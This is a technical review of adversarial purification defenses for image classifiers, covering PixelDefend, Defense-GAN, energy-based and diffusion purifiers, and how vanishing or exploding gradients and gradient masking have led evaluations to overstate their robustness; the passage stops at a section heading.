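# Vanishing gradients in generative and diffusion-based input purification

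## Purification defenses and how they are tested

Adversarial purification is a family of defenses for image classifiers. A generative model (a neural network trained to produce ordinary-looking images) rewrites each incoming image before the classifier processes it, to try to remove any small changes an attacker has made. Researchers test these defenses by attacking them. The strongest attacks use gradients, which measure how the classifier's error responds to each pixel, to decide how to adjust the pixels. Gradients are hard to compute through a purifier because it runs a network many times on each image. A gradient passed back through the whole run may shrink towards zero, blow up, or need more memory than the attacker's hardware has. An attack that fails for one of these reasons produces the same score as an attack that fails because the defense is sound, and since 2017 researchers have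 repeatedly mistaken the first kind of failure for the second.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

Given a classifier f and an image x that it correctly labels y, an adversarial example is an image x′ that f mislabels and that differs from x by no more than a stated amount. Most work measures this difference by the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any one color value. Under a limit ε, the attacker may change every color value in the image by up to ε.

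On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255. Color values run from 0 to 255, so each may change by at most 8, about 3 percent of the range. The usual limit on ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection, is 4/255. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used both limits in a large comparison of published defenses, and the purification literature has largely kept to them.

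Real attackers have no reason to stay within such a limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* but keep the limit because it makes robustness claims precise enough to refute. They add that a defense that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. Withstanding such changes, however, does not show that a defense will work under realistic conditions.

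### Why purification appealed to defenders

The established alternative to purification is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put in its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. At each training step, an attack searches for the perturbation that most increases the classifier's loss, and the classifier then learns from the perturbed image. The method works, but Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, object that most classifiers trained this way resist only the kind of attack they were trained on, and that the training usually takes more computation than standard training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the method scales poorly with model size and reduces accuracy on clean images.

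Purification changes the input to a classifier, not the classifier itself. If f is the classifier and g is the purifier, the defended system is f(g(x)), and g should return nearly the image it received, minus the perturbation. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *PixelDefend*. They hypothesized that adversarial examples work because they lie in regions with almost no training images, where the classifier has not learned how to respond, so they moved each image towards more probable ones. Because g is trained only on clean images, it needs no knowledge of the classifier or the attack, and an operator can add it to a model already in service. Song and colleagues reported that this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32 to 70 percent under the strongest attack they tried.

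Nie and colleagues made the same case five years later for DiffPure, a purifier built on a diffusion model. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, still cite the freedom from retraining as the reason for interest in the approach. Building g independently is convenient for defenders, but it does not constrain the attacker, who can study g as closely as f and search for an image that remains adversarial after g rewrites it.

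### What the attacker knows

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In this literature, the attacker usually tries to cause any wrong label, and the perturbation limit sets how much the attacker can change the input. For the attacker's knowledge, Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system must stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

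*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture, the weights and the whole defense, including the distribution of the random numbers it will draw at test time, but not their values. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret because the defender can easily replace it, like a leaked encryption key.

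"White-box" now implies access to the purifier as well as the classifier, but Song and colleagues used it for attacks with access only to the classifier's weights. Athalye and colleagues recount that Song and colleagues dismissed attacks that also go through the purifier, arguing that its gradients vanish and that such attacks take too much computation. Readers of older purification papers therefore have to check which meaning applies to a reported white-box result.

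A black-box attacker has no access to the target model's weights or gradients. *Defense-GAN* (2018) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker queries the target for labels, trains a substitute model on them, attacks the substitute, and then uses the resulting images on the target, which often misclassifies them too.

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense after that defense is complete. Nearly every defense paper now reports what it calls an adaptive attack, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined from leading conferences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common fault in those evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without considering what the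 new one required. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### PGD and the averaging of gradients

The workhorse is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Starting from x or from a random point near it, the attacker repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇L( f(g(xₜ)), y ) ) )

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label y. Its gradient ∇L has one entry for each color value in the image, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. The step size is α. The projection Π clips each value to within ε of its value in the original image and to the valid color range.

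The sign function follows from the L-infinity limit. For a small move v, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each entry of v times the matching entry of the gradient. Because the limit bounds each entry of v separately, the sum is largest when every entry goes as far as it can in the direction of its gradient entry's sign. Tramèr and colleagues call this the direction of steepest ascent under that norm. A single step of this kind, taken at full size, is the fast gradient sign method of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

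PGD's sign step discards the gradient's magnitude, so a small gradient doesn't weaken an attack on a purifier as long as its signs are correct. The attack weakens when the computer rounds gradient entries to exactly zero, or when numerical error is larger than the remaining entries and makes their signs unreliable.

PGD is trusted because of an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But they tested ordinary classifiers, through which gradients pass easily, so the conjecture gives little reason to trust PGD when a long purification run comes between the pixels and the loss.

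Randomness is a further complication. Most recent purifiers add noise to the image, so the same input yields a different output and a different gradient each time, and a step that suits one draw may be useless for the next. The standard answer is expectation over transformation, or EOT, in which the attacker averages the gradient over n independent runs of the defense:

∇E[ L( f(g(x)), y ) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇L( f(gᵢ(x)), y )

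where gᵢ is the purifier with its i-th set of random draws. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised the method for physical objects, where the "random draws" were camera angles and lighting. Their 3D-printed turtle passed for a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

Averaging gradients over random draws multiplies the computation an attack needs. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, ran PGD for 200 steps with 20 draws per step, or 4,000 forward and backward passes through the purifier for a single image. This much computation is one reason evaluators have often settled for approximate gradients, such as those from BPDA, which runs the real purifier on the forward pass and a simpler function on the backward pass.

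### Robust accuracy and what it can establish

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the defended system still labels correctly under a given attack and a given limit. To make such figures comparable, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that maximize different losses. Both halve their step size when progress stalls and return to the best point found so far. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

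Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 deterministic models from published papers and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them, by more than ten percentage points for 13. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47 to 44 percent, while one defense on the MNIST digit dataset fell from 64 percent to zero. A reader could not have told from the headline accuracies in the original papers which of these two defenses to trust.

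True robustness is the share of images for which no adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit. An attack may miss some of these examples, and the images where it fails are counted as robust, so measured robustness is an upper bound. A failed attack doesn't prove that a defense is robust, because a better attack might succeed and lower the figure. Carlini and colleagues therefore call robustness a negative goal. Proofs of robustness exist for some specially constructed defenses, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, they typically cover perturbations smaller than those that are already imperceptible.

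Like any attack, AutoAttack gives an upper estimate of a defense's robustness. Its designers proposed it as a minimal test. For randomized defenses, they averaged each gradient over 20 runs and dropped FAB, whose examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise undoes them. AutoAttack proved weaker than PGD with EOT against diffusion purifiers. When Lee and Kim switched to PGD with EOT, the robust accuracy of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 fell from 63.6 to 46.8 percent, with the same purifier and perturbation limit. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models, but still uses it (with full gradients) to keep its results comparable with those of adversarial training.

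### Gradient masking

A defense masks its gradients when it "does not have useful gradients" for an attacker to follow, a phrase Athalye and colleagues take from earlier work. Adversarial examples still exist, but the usual method of finding them no longer works. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) gave an early demonstration in which direct attacks on a classifier failed, but examples made on a substitute model still fooled it.

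Croce and Hein report a CIFAR-10 classifier that had 81.3 percent accuracy on clean images and kept 79.7 percent under their improved PGD with the standard loss. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 48 percent. The PGD result overstated the classifier's robustness because its raw scores were so large that the loss gradient rounded to zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work much better without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

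A gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one is among five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack is strictly stronger, so a worse result suggests that it got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. Extra knowledge cannot hurt an attacker unless the gradient it supplies is misleading.
- Attacks with no perturbation limit fall short of 100 percent success, although the attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else.
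- Random sampling within the limit, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based search missed.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate, even though every perturbation that was available before is still available.

Evaluators still run these checks. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests diffusion purifiers on images of web-shop pages, raised the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 128/255 and reports that accuracy fell to 30 percent for one purifier and 35 percent for another. Accuracy should fall as the limit rises, but this test used only ten pages. In a separate check on twenty pages, running the attack for longer and adding a restart lowered the accuracy of one of the two purifiers by a further 15 points. An evaluation can therefore pass a test for gradient masking and still overstate robustness because the attack stopped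 too soon.

Black-box attacks are a particularly weak test for gradient masking in randomized purifiers. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that existing gradient-free attacks did badly on randomized models, and Croce and Hein's results support this. On one randomized classifier, Square Attack left 79 percent accuracy, while their improved PGD with averaged gradients left 49 percent. A black-box attack's failure on a diffusion purifier therefore doesn't show whether the purifier's gradients are masked.

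Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking caused by a defense's design, and they distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense contains a non-differentiable or numerically unstable step. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defense draws random numbers at test time. Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense repeatedly feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next, which makes the whole computation behave like an extremely deep network.

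*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The paper classified the two generative purifiers in the sample, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, as having vanishing and exploding gradients. Diffusion purifiers have stochastic gradients in addition to these. Expectation over transformation (EOT) can average out the randomness, but it cannot restore a gradient that has vanished in every run.

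## How PixelCNN, GAN, energy-based and diffusion purifiers work

A purifier's output has to stay related to its input, or the classifier would label an unrelated image, but this dependence can also preserve the perturbation. PixelDefend limits how far each color value can change. Defense-GAN searches for the image closest to the input that its generator can produce. Energy-based purifiers update the image for a set number of steps, and diffusion purifiers add noise to the image and then remove it.

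### PixelDefend

PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a network that assigns a probability to an image by working through it in reading order. Each color value gets a probability that depends on all the values before it, and the probability of the image is the product:

p(X) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Song and colleagues trained this model on clean images and found that it gave adversarial images systematically lower probabilities, even when the perturbation was only 3 percent of the color range. Random noise of the same size also lowered the probability, but it reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy by only five points, while PGD reduced it to zero. Low probability therefore cannot fully explain why adversarial examples work, and a purifier that raises an image's probability may leave the harmful part of the perturbation in place.

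The purifier's task is to find the most probable image X* close to the input X:

maximize p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

Solving this exactly would take far too much computation. Song and colleagues tried a standard gradient-based optimizer, but from most starting points it made the image less probable. They instead used a greedy procedure that goes through every row, column and color channel in turn. At each position, PixelCNN computes the probabilities of all 256 possible values, given those already chosen. The algorithm then picks the most probable value within ε_defend of the original and does not revise it later. A 32-by-32 color image takes 3,072 of these sequential choices.

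For CIFAR-10, ε_defend was deliberately set to 16, above the 8 usually allowed to attackers. The purified image can then differ from the clean image by up to 24 color levels, 8 from the attacker and 16 from the purifier. A much larger setting would turn every input into the same highly probable picture. Even at 16, purification lowered accuracy on clean images from 92 to 85 percent.

With a normally trained ResNet classifier, PixelDefend raised accuracy at 8/255 from zero to 46 percent under the strongest attack tested. At 16/255, accuracy with PixelDefend was 24 percent. The better-known figure of 70 percent comes from combining an adversarially trained classifier with an adaptive version of PixelDefend that leaves already probable images unchanged. Song and colleagues chose that version's probability threshold with the possible attacks in mind, and they acknowledge that this version is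 no longer independent of the attack. All these figures come from attacks on the classifier alone, so they measure PixelDefend's performance against an attacker who ignores it.

### Defense-GAN

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns a short random vector z into an image, and the second network learns to tell these images from real ones. *Defense-GAN* keeps only the trained generator. Given an input x, it searches for the vector whose image comes closest:

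z* = argmin ‖G(z) − x‖²

The classifier then receives G(z*) in place of x. The search uses gradient descent on z, with 200 steps from each of 10 random starting vectors in the main experiments. The restarts are important because the loss has many local minima.

PixelDefend can return any image within a fixed distance of the input. Defense-GAN can return an image at any distance from the input, but only one that its generator can produce. Clean images should lie near something the generator can produce, and adversarial perturbations should not. For clean images, *Defense-GAN* cites a proof that the distance shrinks to zero if the generator has enough capacity and its training converges. It only hypothesizes the claim about perturbations, and one of its own experiments is evidence against this. Under a black-box attack, accuracy first improved as the search ran longer and then declined, because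 a long search began to reproduce some of the adversarial noise.

The Defense-GAN experiments used small grayscale images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3 of the pixel range, nearly ten times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, one classifier had 93.4 percent accuracy on clean images and 10.2 percent under a one-step white-box attack. Defense-GAN raised accuracy under the attack to 87.9 percent. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 99.7, 21.7 and 98.8 percent.

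The black-box results cast doubt on this picture. Against the same Fashion-MNIST classifier, with the same perturbation limit and purifier settings, one-step attacks built on two substitute models reduced accuracy to 58.6 and 47.9 percent. Attackers with less knowledge did far better, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign of gradient masking. *Defense-GAN* attributes the white-box results to the difficulty of passing a gradient back through 200 search steps. It reports that accuracy on MNIST under the white-box attack was 94.7 percent with 25 steps, compared with 98.8 percent with 200. But a shorter search also reconstructs images less well, so some of that difference may be unrelated to the attack. The rest would show only that the attack was hard to carry out.

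### Energy-based purification

An energy-based model uses a network U that gives each image a single number, its energy, with low energy for probable images:

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it for images, but it does not depend on x, so it drops out of the gradient. That is enough to run Langevin sampling, which repeats the update

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) · ∇U(xₖ) + τ · nₖ

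where τ is a small step size and nₖ is fresh Gaussian noise. Each update moves the image slightly downhill in energy and jostles it at random.

If the updates continue for long enough, they erase both the perturbation and the original content of the image. The defense in *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) relies on the long period before this happens, when the chain stays among images of the same class. It works if the perturbation fades during that period, so the number of steps matters. Hill and colleagues found almost no robustness with 100 steps or fewer. Robustness rose gradually with longer chains and leveled off at around 2,000 steps. They chose 1,500 steps as a compromise between robustness, clean accuracy and computation time.

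Earlier energy-based models could not have run for so long because their images looked realistic after a short chain but became garish after a long one. Hill and colleagues fixed this by switching the training algorithm from Adam to plain stochastic gradient descent partway through.

Hill and colleagues also had to decide how to define a randomized defense's label, because some images received different labels on different runs, even without an attack. They defined the classifier's output as its average over all possible runs, which they approximated with 150. An attack then has to change this average, so a single misclassified run doesn't count as a success. Classifying one image this way takes 225,000 evaluations of the energy gradient.

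Hill and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had 95.3 percent accuracy on clean images and 0 percent under attack. With purification, clean accuracy fell to 84.12 percent, and accuracy under a PGD attack on the classifier alone was 78.91 percent. They then ran BPDA with EOT, which replaced the purifier's gradient with that of the identity function, and accuracy fell to 54.9 percent. So 24 points of the apparent robustness depended on the attacker ignoring the purifier.

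The 54.9 percent was still above the 45.8 percent they list for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and they concluded that purification could now compete with it. But the purifier faced a weaker attack. PGD had exact gradients for the adversarially trained classifier, while the attack on the purifier computed gradients as if the 1,500 Langevin updates did nothing. Even this attack took two and a half days on four graphics cards to cover the test set.

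### DiffPure and its two equations

A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of noise. The forward process, which needs no learning, is a stochastic differential equation, an equation for change that includes a random term:

dx = −½ β(t) x dt + √β(t) dw

Time t runs from 0 to 1, β(t) sets the rate of noising, and dw is a tiny increment of Gaussian noise. The first term shrinks the image towards zero while the second adds noise, until at t = 1 practically nothing but noise is left. DiffPure, the purifier of Nie and colleagues, stops much earlier, at a time t*. The equation has a simple solution, so the purifier can jump there from the adversarial image xₐ in one calculation:

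x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · n, where α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

and n is Gaussian noise. From there it solves the reverse equation back to t = 0:

dx̂ = −½ β(t) [ x̂ + 2 s(x̂, t) ] dt + √β(t) dw̄

The score network s estimates the direction that would make a noisy image more probable at its current noise level. Time runs backward, so dt is negative and the bracketed term scales the pixel values back up and moves the image in the estimated direction. The last term adds new random noise at every step. The equation has no simple solution, so a numerical solver takes many small steps and calls the score network at each one, and these calls form DiffPure's purification chain.

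The score network in diffusion purification has learned a direction for every noise level, whereas the energy-based model in Langevin purification has only one, suited to clean images. Nie and colleagues tested how much this matters by running Langevin updates with DiffPure's score network fixed at the lowest noise level. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 38.54 percent, compared with 70.64 percent for DiffPure.

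For CIFAR-10 they used t* = 0.1. On a scale where colors run from −1 to 1, the usual noise schedule then multiplies the image by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. A perturbation of 8/255 is 0.06 on this scale, so the noise is about five times as large at any one color value.

### What DiffPure's theorems establish

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first shows that as t grows in the forward process, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between clean and adversarial images shrinks steadily. Nie and colleagues conclude that noise washes out the perturbations, and that some t* must bring the two distributions arbitrarily close.

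The proof requires only that the two distributions be reasonably smooth, not that one be adversarial, so it would apply equally to photographs of cats and photographs of dogs. Noise brings those distributions together too, which a purifier must avoid. The theorem also gives no rate, so it doesn't show that the adversarial gap has closed by t* = 0.1 while the gap between cats and dogs is still open.

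The theorem also concerns distributions, while an attacker works on one image at a time. The divergence between the two distributions can fall while a particular image keeps its perturbation, and the theorem does not bound the worst case. An attacker running PGD searches for such images after the defender has fixed t*.

When a clean image x and an adversarial version x + δ are both noised to t* = 0.1, the resulting distributions of noisy images have the same spread but different centers. If the attacker has moved all 3,072 color values by the full 8/255, the centers are about ten standard deviations apart. The noise hides the perturbation at each separate color value, but the overall pattern remains because thousands of small coordinated changes add up, while independent noise mostly cancels. Whether the pattern reaches the classifier then depends on the score network, and the theorem does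 not cover that step.

The second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image x̂(0) and the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ · √(exp(2γ) − 1) + C₂ · γ, where γ = ½ ∫₀^t* β(s) ds

C₁ depends on the number of color values, and C₂ depends on the score network's largest possible output. The last two terms grow with t*, so Nie and colleagues interpret the theorem as a reason to keep t* small so that the image doesn't lose its content.

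That reading is fair, but the theorem does not show that purification helps. The bound is lowest when t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing and the distance is just the size of the perturbation. The bound is also so loose that an image could meet it and look nothing like the original. At t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the second term alone exceeds 26, while the perturbation has a length of at most 3.5.

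The stronger evidence for the trade-off is experimental. As Nie and colleagues raised t*, accuracy on clean images fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best setting was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the kind of attack. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that the best setting also varies between images. One picture of a dog was labeled "frog" after 100 steps of noise, DiffPure's usual amount, but "dog" after 60. Other images needed more than 100 steps to remove the perturbation. They therefore set the noise level for each image from the size of the score network's output, which grew with the perturbation in their tests. They report gains in both clean and robust accuracy, but an attacker can also try to influence the noise level because it now depends on the input.

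### DiffPure's first results

With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, Nie and colleagues reported 89.02 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 70.64 percent under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture, without extra training data, had 65.24 percent robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues averaged gradients over 20 runs and tested robust accuracy on only 512 images, because the attack took too much computation to run on the full test set. Stronger attacks have since lowered the 70.64 percent figure considerably.

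In the DiffPure paper's own comparisons, the purifier kept 81.40 percent accuracy under BPDA with EOT, the attack that Hill and colleagues had used. That is a large improvement on the 54.9 percent for energy-based purification. It is also nearly 11 points above DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack, which suggests that BPDA evaluations had been overstating the robustness of purifiers all along.

Nie and colleagues also tried a deterministic version of the reverse process, without the fresh noise added at each step. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79 percent, but robust accuracy dropped by 31 points, to 39.86 percent. They suggest that randomness makes the defense stronger. The same drop would appear if randomness merely made the gradient harder to estimate from 20 runs, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

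### Steering the denoising with the input

DiffPure makes no further use of the input after the noising step. If t* is large, the reverse process may therefore wander off to a different picture. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, tried to prevent this by pulling each denoising step back towards the input. Their purifier, GDMP, works in discrete steps. An ordinary diffusion model draws the next, less noisy image from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance Σ, both supplied by the network. GDMP shifts the mean:

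μ → μ − sₜ · Σ · ∇D(xₜ, xₐ,ₜ)

Here xₜ is the current image and xₐ,ₜ is the input with the same amount of noise added. D measures how different they are, using mean squared error or SSIM, a standard index of structural similarity. The factor sₜ sets the strength of the pull.

Choosing sₜ is delicate, since the input is the adversarial image. Too weak a pull loses the content, and too strong a pull restores the perturbation. Wang and colleagues set it in proportion to the ratio of noise to perturbation:

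sₜ = a · 3√(1 − αₜ) / (ε√αₜ)

where αₜ is the discrete counterpart of α(t), ε is the attacker's perturbation limit and a is a constant found by trial. The guidance is strong early on, when noise covers the perturbation, and fades towards the end. Because ε appears in the formula, the defender has to assume how large the attack will be, which weakens the claim that purifiers need no knowledge of it.

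GDMP also repeats the whole cycle of noising and denoising, because several short rounds did better than one long one in Wang and colleagues' tests. With four rounds of 36 steps on CIFAR-10, they reported 90.1 percent robust accuracy against an attack that ignored the purifier. Without guidance, robust accuracy was 88.74 percent, so guidance contributed little in this setting. With two rounds of 50 steps, robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT was 79.57 percent.

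*Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) uses a robust classifier for guidance, whereas GDMP uses a simple distance measure. The classifier's predicted label therefore influences the purified image, so the purifier loses some of the independence from the classifier that made purification attractive.

### Using the input only as guidance

Guidance also allows the reverse process to start without the input. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) starts from pure Gaussian noise and uses the adversarial image only in the guidance term. The stated reason is that a noised input still carries corrupted structure, which can keep the reverse process near an adversarial image.

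Song and Lai (2023), in *MimicDiffusion*, took up the same idea and asked how to keep the perturbation out of the guidance too. At each step the model forms an estimate x̂ₜ of the finished image. If the guidance uses squared distance to the input x + δ, its gradient with respect to this estimate is 2(x̂ₜ − x − δ), which contains the perturbation in full. They replaced squared distance with the sum of absolute differences, whose gradient is

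sign(x̂ₜ − x − δ)

This records only whether each color value is too high or too low. Wherever the estimate differs from the clean image by more than ε, the perturbation is too small to change the sign, so the guidance is the same as it would be with a clean input. Song and Lai prove this when every color value differs by more than ε. Where the difference is smaller, the perturbation can flip signs, and the guidance may pull the estimate towards the adversarial image.

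Two measures address the close range. The first adds a second guidance term that enlarges both images fourfold by interpolation before comparing them, which is meant to increase the distance. The total does increase because there are more pixels to sum, but interpolation only blends neighboring differences, so the individual differences, on which the proof depends, stay about the same size. The second measure applies guidance only in the middle of the chain, from 50 percent of the noise schedule down to 20 percent, so the image being formed has no connection to the input for the first half of the denoising.

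Song and Lai reported 92.67 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, only 0.65 points below the 93.32 percent accuracy on clean images. Without the second guidance term, robust accuracy was 22.78 percent, so that term accounted for most of the effect, even though the theory behind it is weak.

MimicDiffusion's apparent robustness may instead come from the sign function, whose derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump from −1 to 1. The input affects the output only through this function. For any fixed set of random draws, a small enough change to the input therefore leaves the purified image unchanged, and the true gradient is zero. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks would have no gradient to follow, and its gradient-free attack, Square Attack, does poorly against randomized defenses.

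BPDA does not need the true gradient, and Song and Lai still measured 92 percent under BPDA with EOT. That is better evidence, but the identity function is a natural approximation for a purifier that makes small corrections to its input. MimicDiffusion builds a new image from noise, so there is much less reason to expect the approximation to give an attacker a useful gradient direction.

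## How gradients vanish, explode or become unaffordable

MimicDiffusion's sign function can cut off an attacker's gradient in a single operation, but Langevin and diffusion chains usually contain no such operation. Each of their steps is differentiable, so any gradient problem must come from combining many steps, from rounding, or from hardware limits.

### The gradient as a product of Jacobians

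Suppose a purifier runs N steps, turning the input x₀ into x₁, then x₂, and finally x_N, which goes to the classifier. Each step has a Jacobian, a table of the rates at which every color value after the step responds to every color value before it. For a CIFAR-10 image, the table has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

∇L(x₀) = J₁ᵀ · J₂ᵀ · … · J_Nᵀ · ∇L(x_N)

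where Jₖ is the Jacobian of step k and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. Backpropagation works through this product from right to left. It starts with the classifier's gradient and multiplies it by one Jacobian at a time, from the last step to the first.

If the image were a single number and every step had the same derivative, the product would be that derivative raised to the number of steps. A hundred steps at 0.9 multiply the gradient by about 0.00003, and a hundred steps at 1.1 multiply it by about 13,800. Real Jacobians can shrink a gradient in some directions and stretch it in others. The gradient is certain to vanish only if every step shrinks every direction, and it explodes only if the stretched directions roughly line up from one step to the next.

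The scalar example misleads in one respect, because the factor for each step stays the same however many steps there are. In a purifier, a longer chain often means smaller steps. For the Langevin update the Jacobian is

J = I − (τ²/2) · ∇²U

where I is the identity and ∇²U is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy, which measures its curvature. Hill and colleagues used τ = 0.01, so each step differs from the identity by only 0.00005 times the curvature. In a direction where the curvature stays at 1, all 1,500 steps together multiply the gradient by 0.93. At a curvature of 100 they multiply it by about 0.0005, and at −100 by about 1,800. The same number of steps can therefore preserve, destroy or inflate a gradient, depending on the shape of the energy along the way.

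A DiffPure step of size h has a similar form:

J = I + β(t) · h · ( ½ I + ∂s/∂x )

Halving the step size h doubles the number of steps but also halves how far each step's derivative is from the identity. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that the fresh noise in each step does not depend on the image, so it drops out of the derivative. The noise affects the gradient only by changing the noisy images that the score network receives.

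### Four conditions behind a failed attack

When PGD fails against a purifier, the gradient may be in any of four conditions:

- It is numerically zero. The true gradient is not zero, but the computer has rounded it to zero. Adversarial examples may be plentiful.
- It is huge and erratic. The gradient is right for an extremely small change to the input and useless for a change the size of an attack step.
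- It is correct but too large to compute. The attacker could follow it if the hardware had enough memory.
- It is small because the function really is flat. Changing the input slightly does leave the purified image almost as it was.

Only flatness counts in the defense's favor, and only over the region where the function is flat. A staircase function, for example, has zero gradient almost everywhere but still increases from one step to the next.

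An evaluator can often tell these conditions apart without a better attack. They can change the input slightly, rerun the purifier with the same random draws, and compare the change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. If the gradient is zero but the loss changes, the likely cause is rounding. If the prediction holds only for very small changes to the input, the gradient is erratic. If the loss barely changes for input changes of any size up to the perturbation limit, the function is flat in the directions tested. The first two tests require the gradient, but the flatness test needs only forward runs, so an evaluator without enough memory to compute a gradient can still use it.

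PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so shrinking them all equally does no harm until they round to zero. Single-precision arithmetic can represent positive numbers as small as about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a gradient that starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth at each step rounds to zero after about 980 steps, compared with about 160 in half precision.

### PixelDefend's unrolled attack

Song and colleagues tried to attack PixelDefend end to end. They unrolled the purifier's sequence of choices into one long differentiable network and ran the basic iterative method, an early form of PGD. The attack returned images identical to the originals. Attacking 100 images took about 10 hours on one graphics card, or six minutes each, while PixelDefend purified 3.6 images a second on the same model of card. Song and colleagues concluded that the network was too deep and its gradients had vanished.

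The images were identical to the originals and not just harmless, which suggests that the gradients were exactly zero. At each step, the attack moves a color value by one whole level in the direction of the gradient's sign, however small the gradient is. Unless a value is already at the end of the color range, a step leaves it unchanged only if its gradient is zero. Some values might have moved up and then back down, but it is hard to believe that all 3,072 did.

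The attack also started from the original image, without the random offset that PGD often uses, and PixelDefend is deterministic. If the first gradient was zero everywhere, every later step would have computed the same zeros. So if Song and colleagues meant "identical" literally, the gradients were almost certainly numerically zero, because merely small gradients cannot explain the result.

The unchanged images are consistent with two possible causes. One is depth. PixelDefend makes 3,072 choices in sequence, and if each shrank the gradient by an average of about 3.3 percent, a gradient of 1 would become too small for single precision to represent. The other is the way each choice is made. Picking the most probable of 256 values is not differentiable, so an attacker has to replace it with a smooth approximation. When one value is far more probable than the rest, the approximation hardly responds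 to its inputs, and its derivative can be close to zero after a single step.

Song and colleagues had two further reasons to think that adversarial examples for the whole system would be hard to find. One was that the optimizer they first tried for purification had failed, which they attributed to PixelCNN's "rugged gradient landscape". This is weak evidence about how hard an attack would be, because that optimizer was searching for the most probable image, which is the defender's task.

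The other reason was that PixelCNN and the classifier have separate weights, so changes that make an image more probable should have little to do with changes that make the classifier wrong. This argument concerns whether adversarial examples exist, so it could be right even if the attack was broken. But Athalye and colleagues later found many such examples without differentiating the unrolled network, which showed that the unchanged images had been a case of gradient masking.

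### Chaos in Langevin purification

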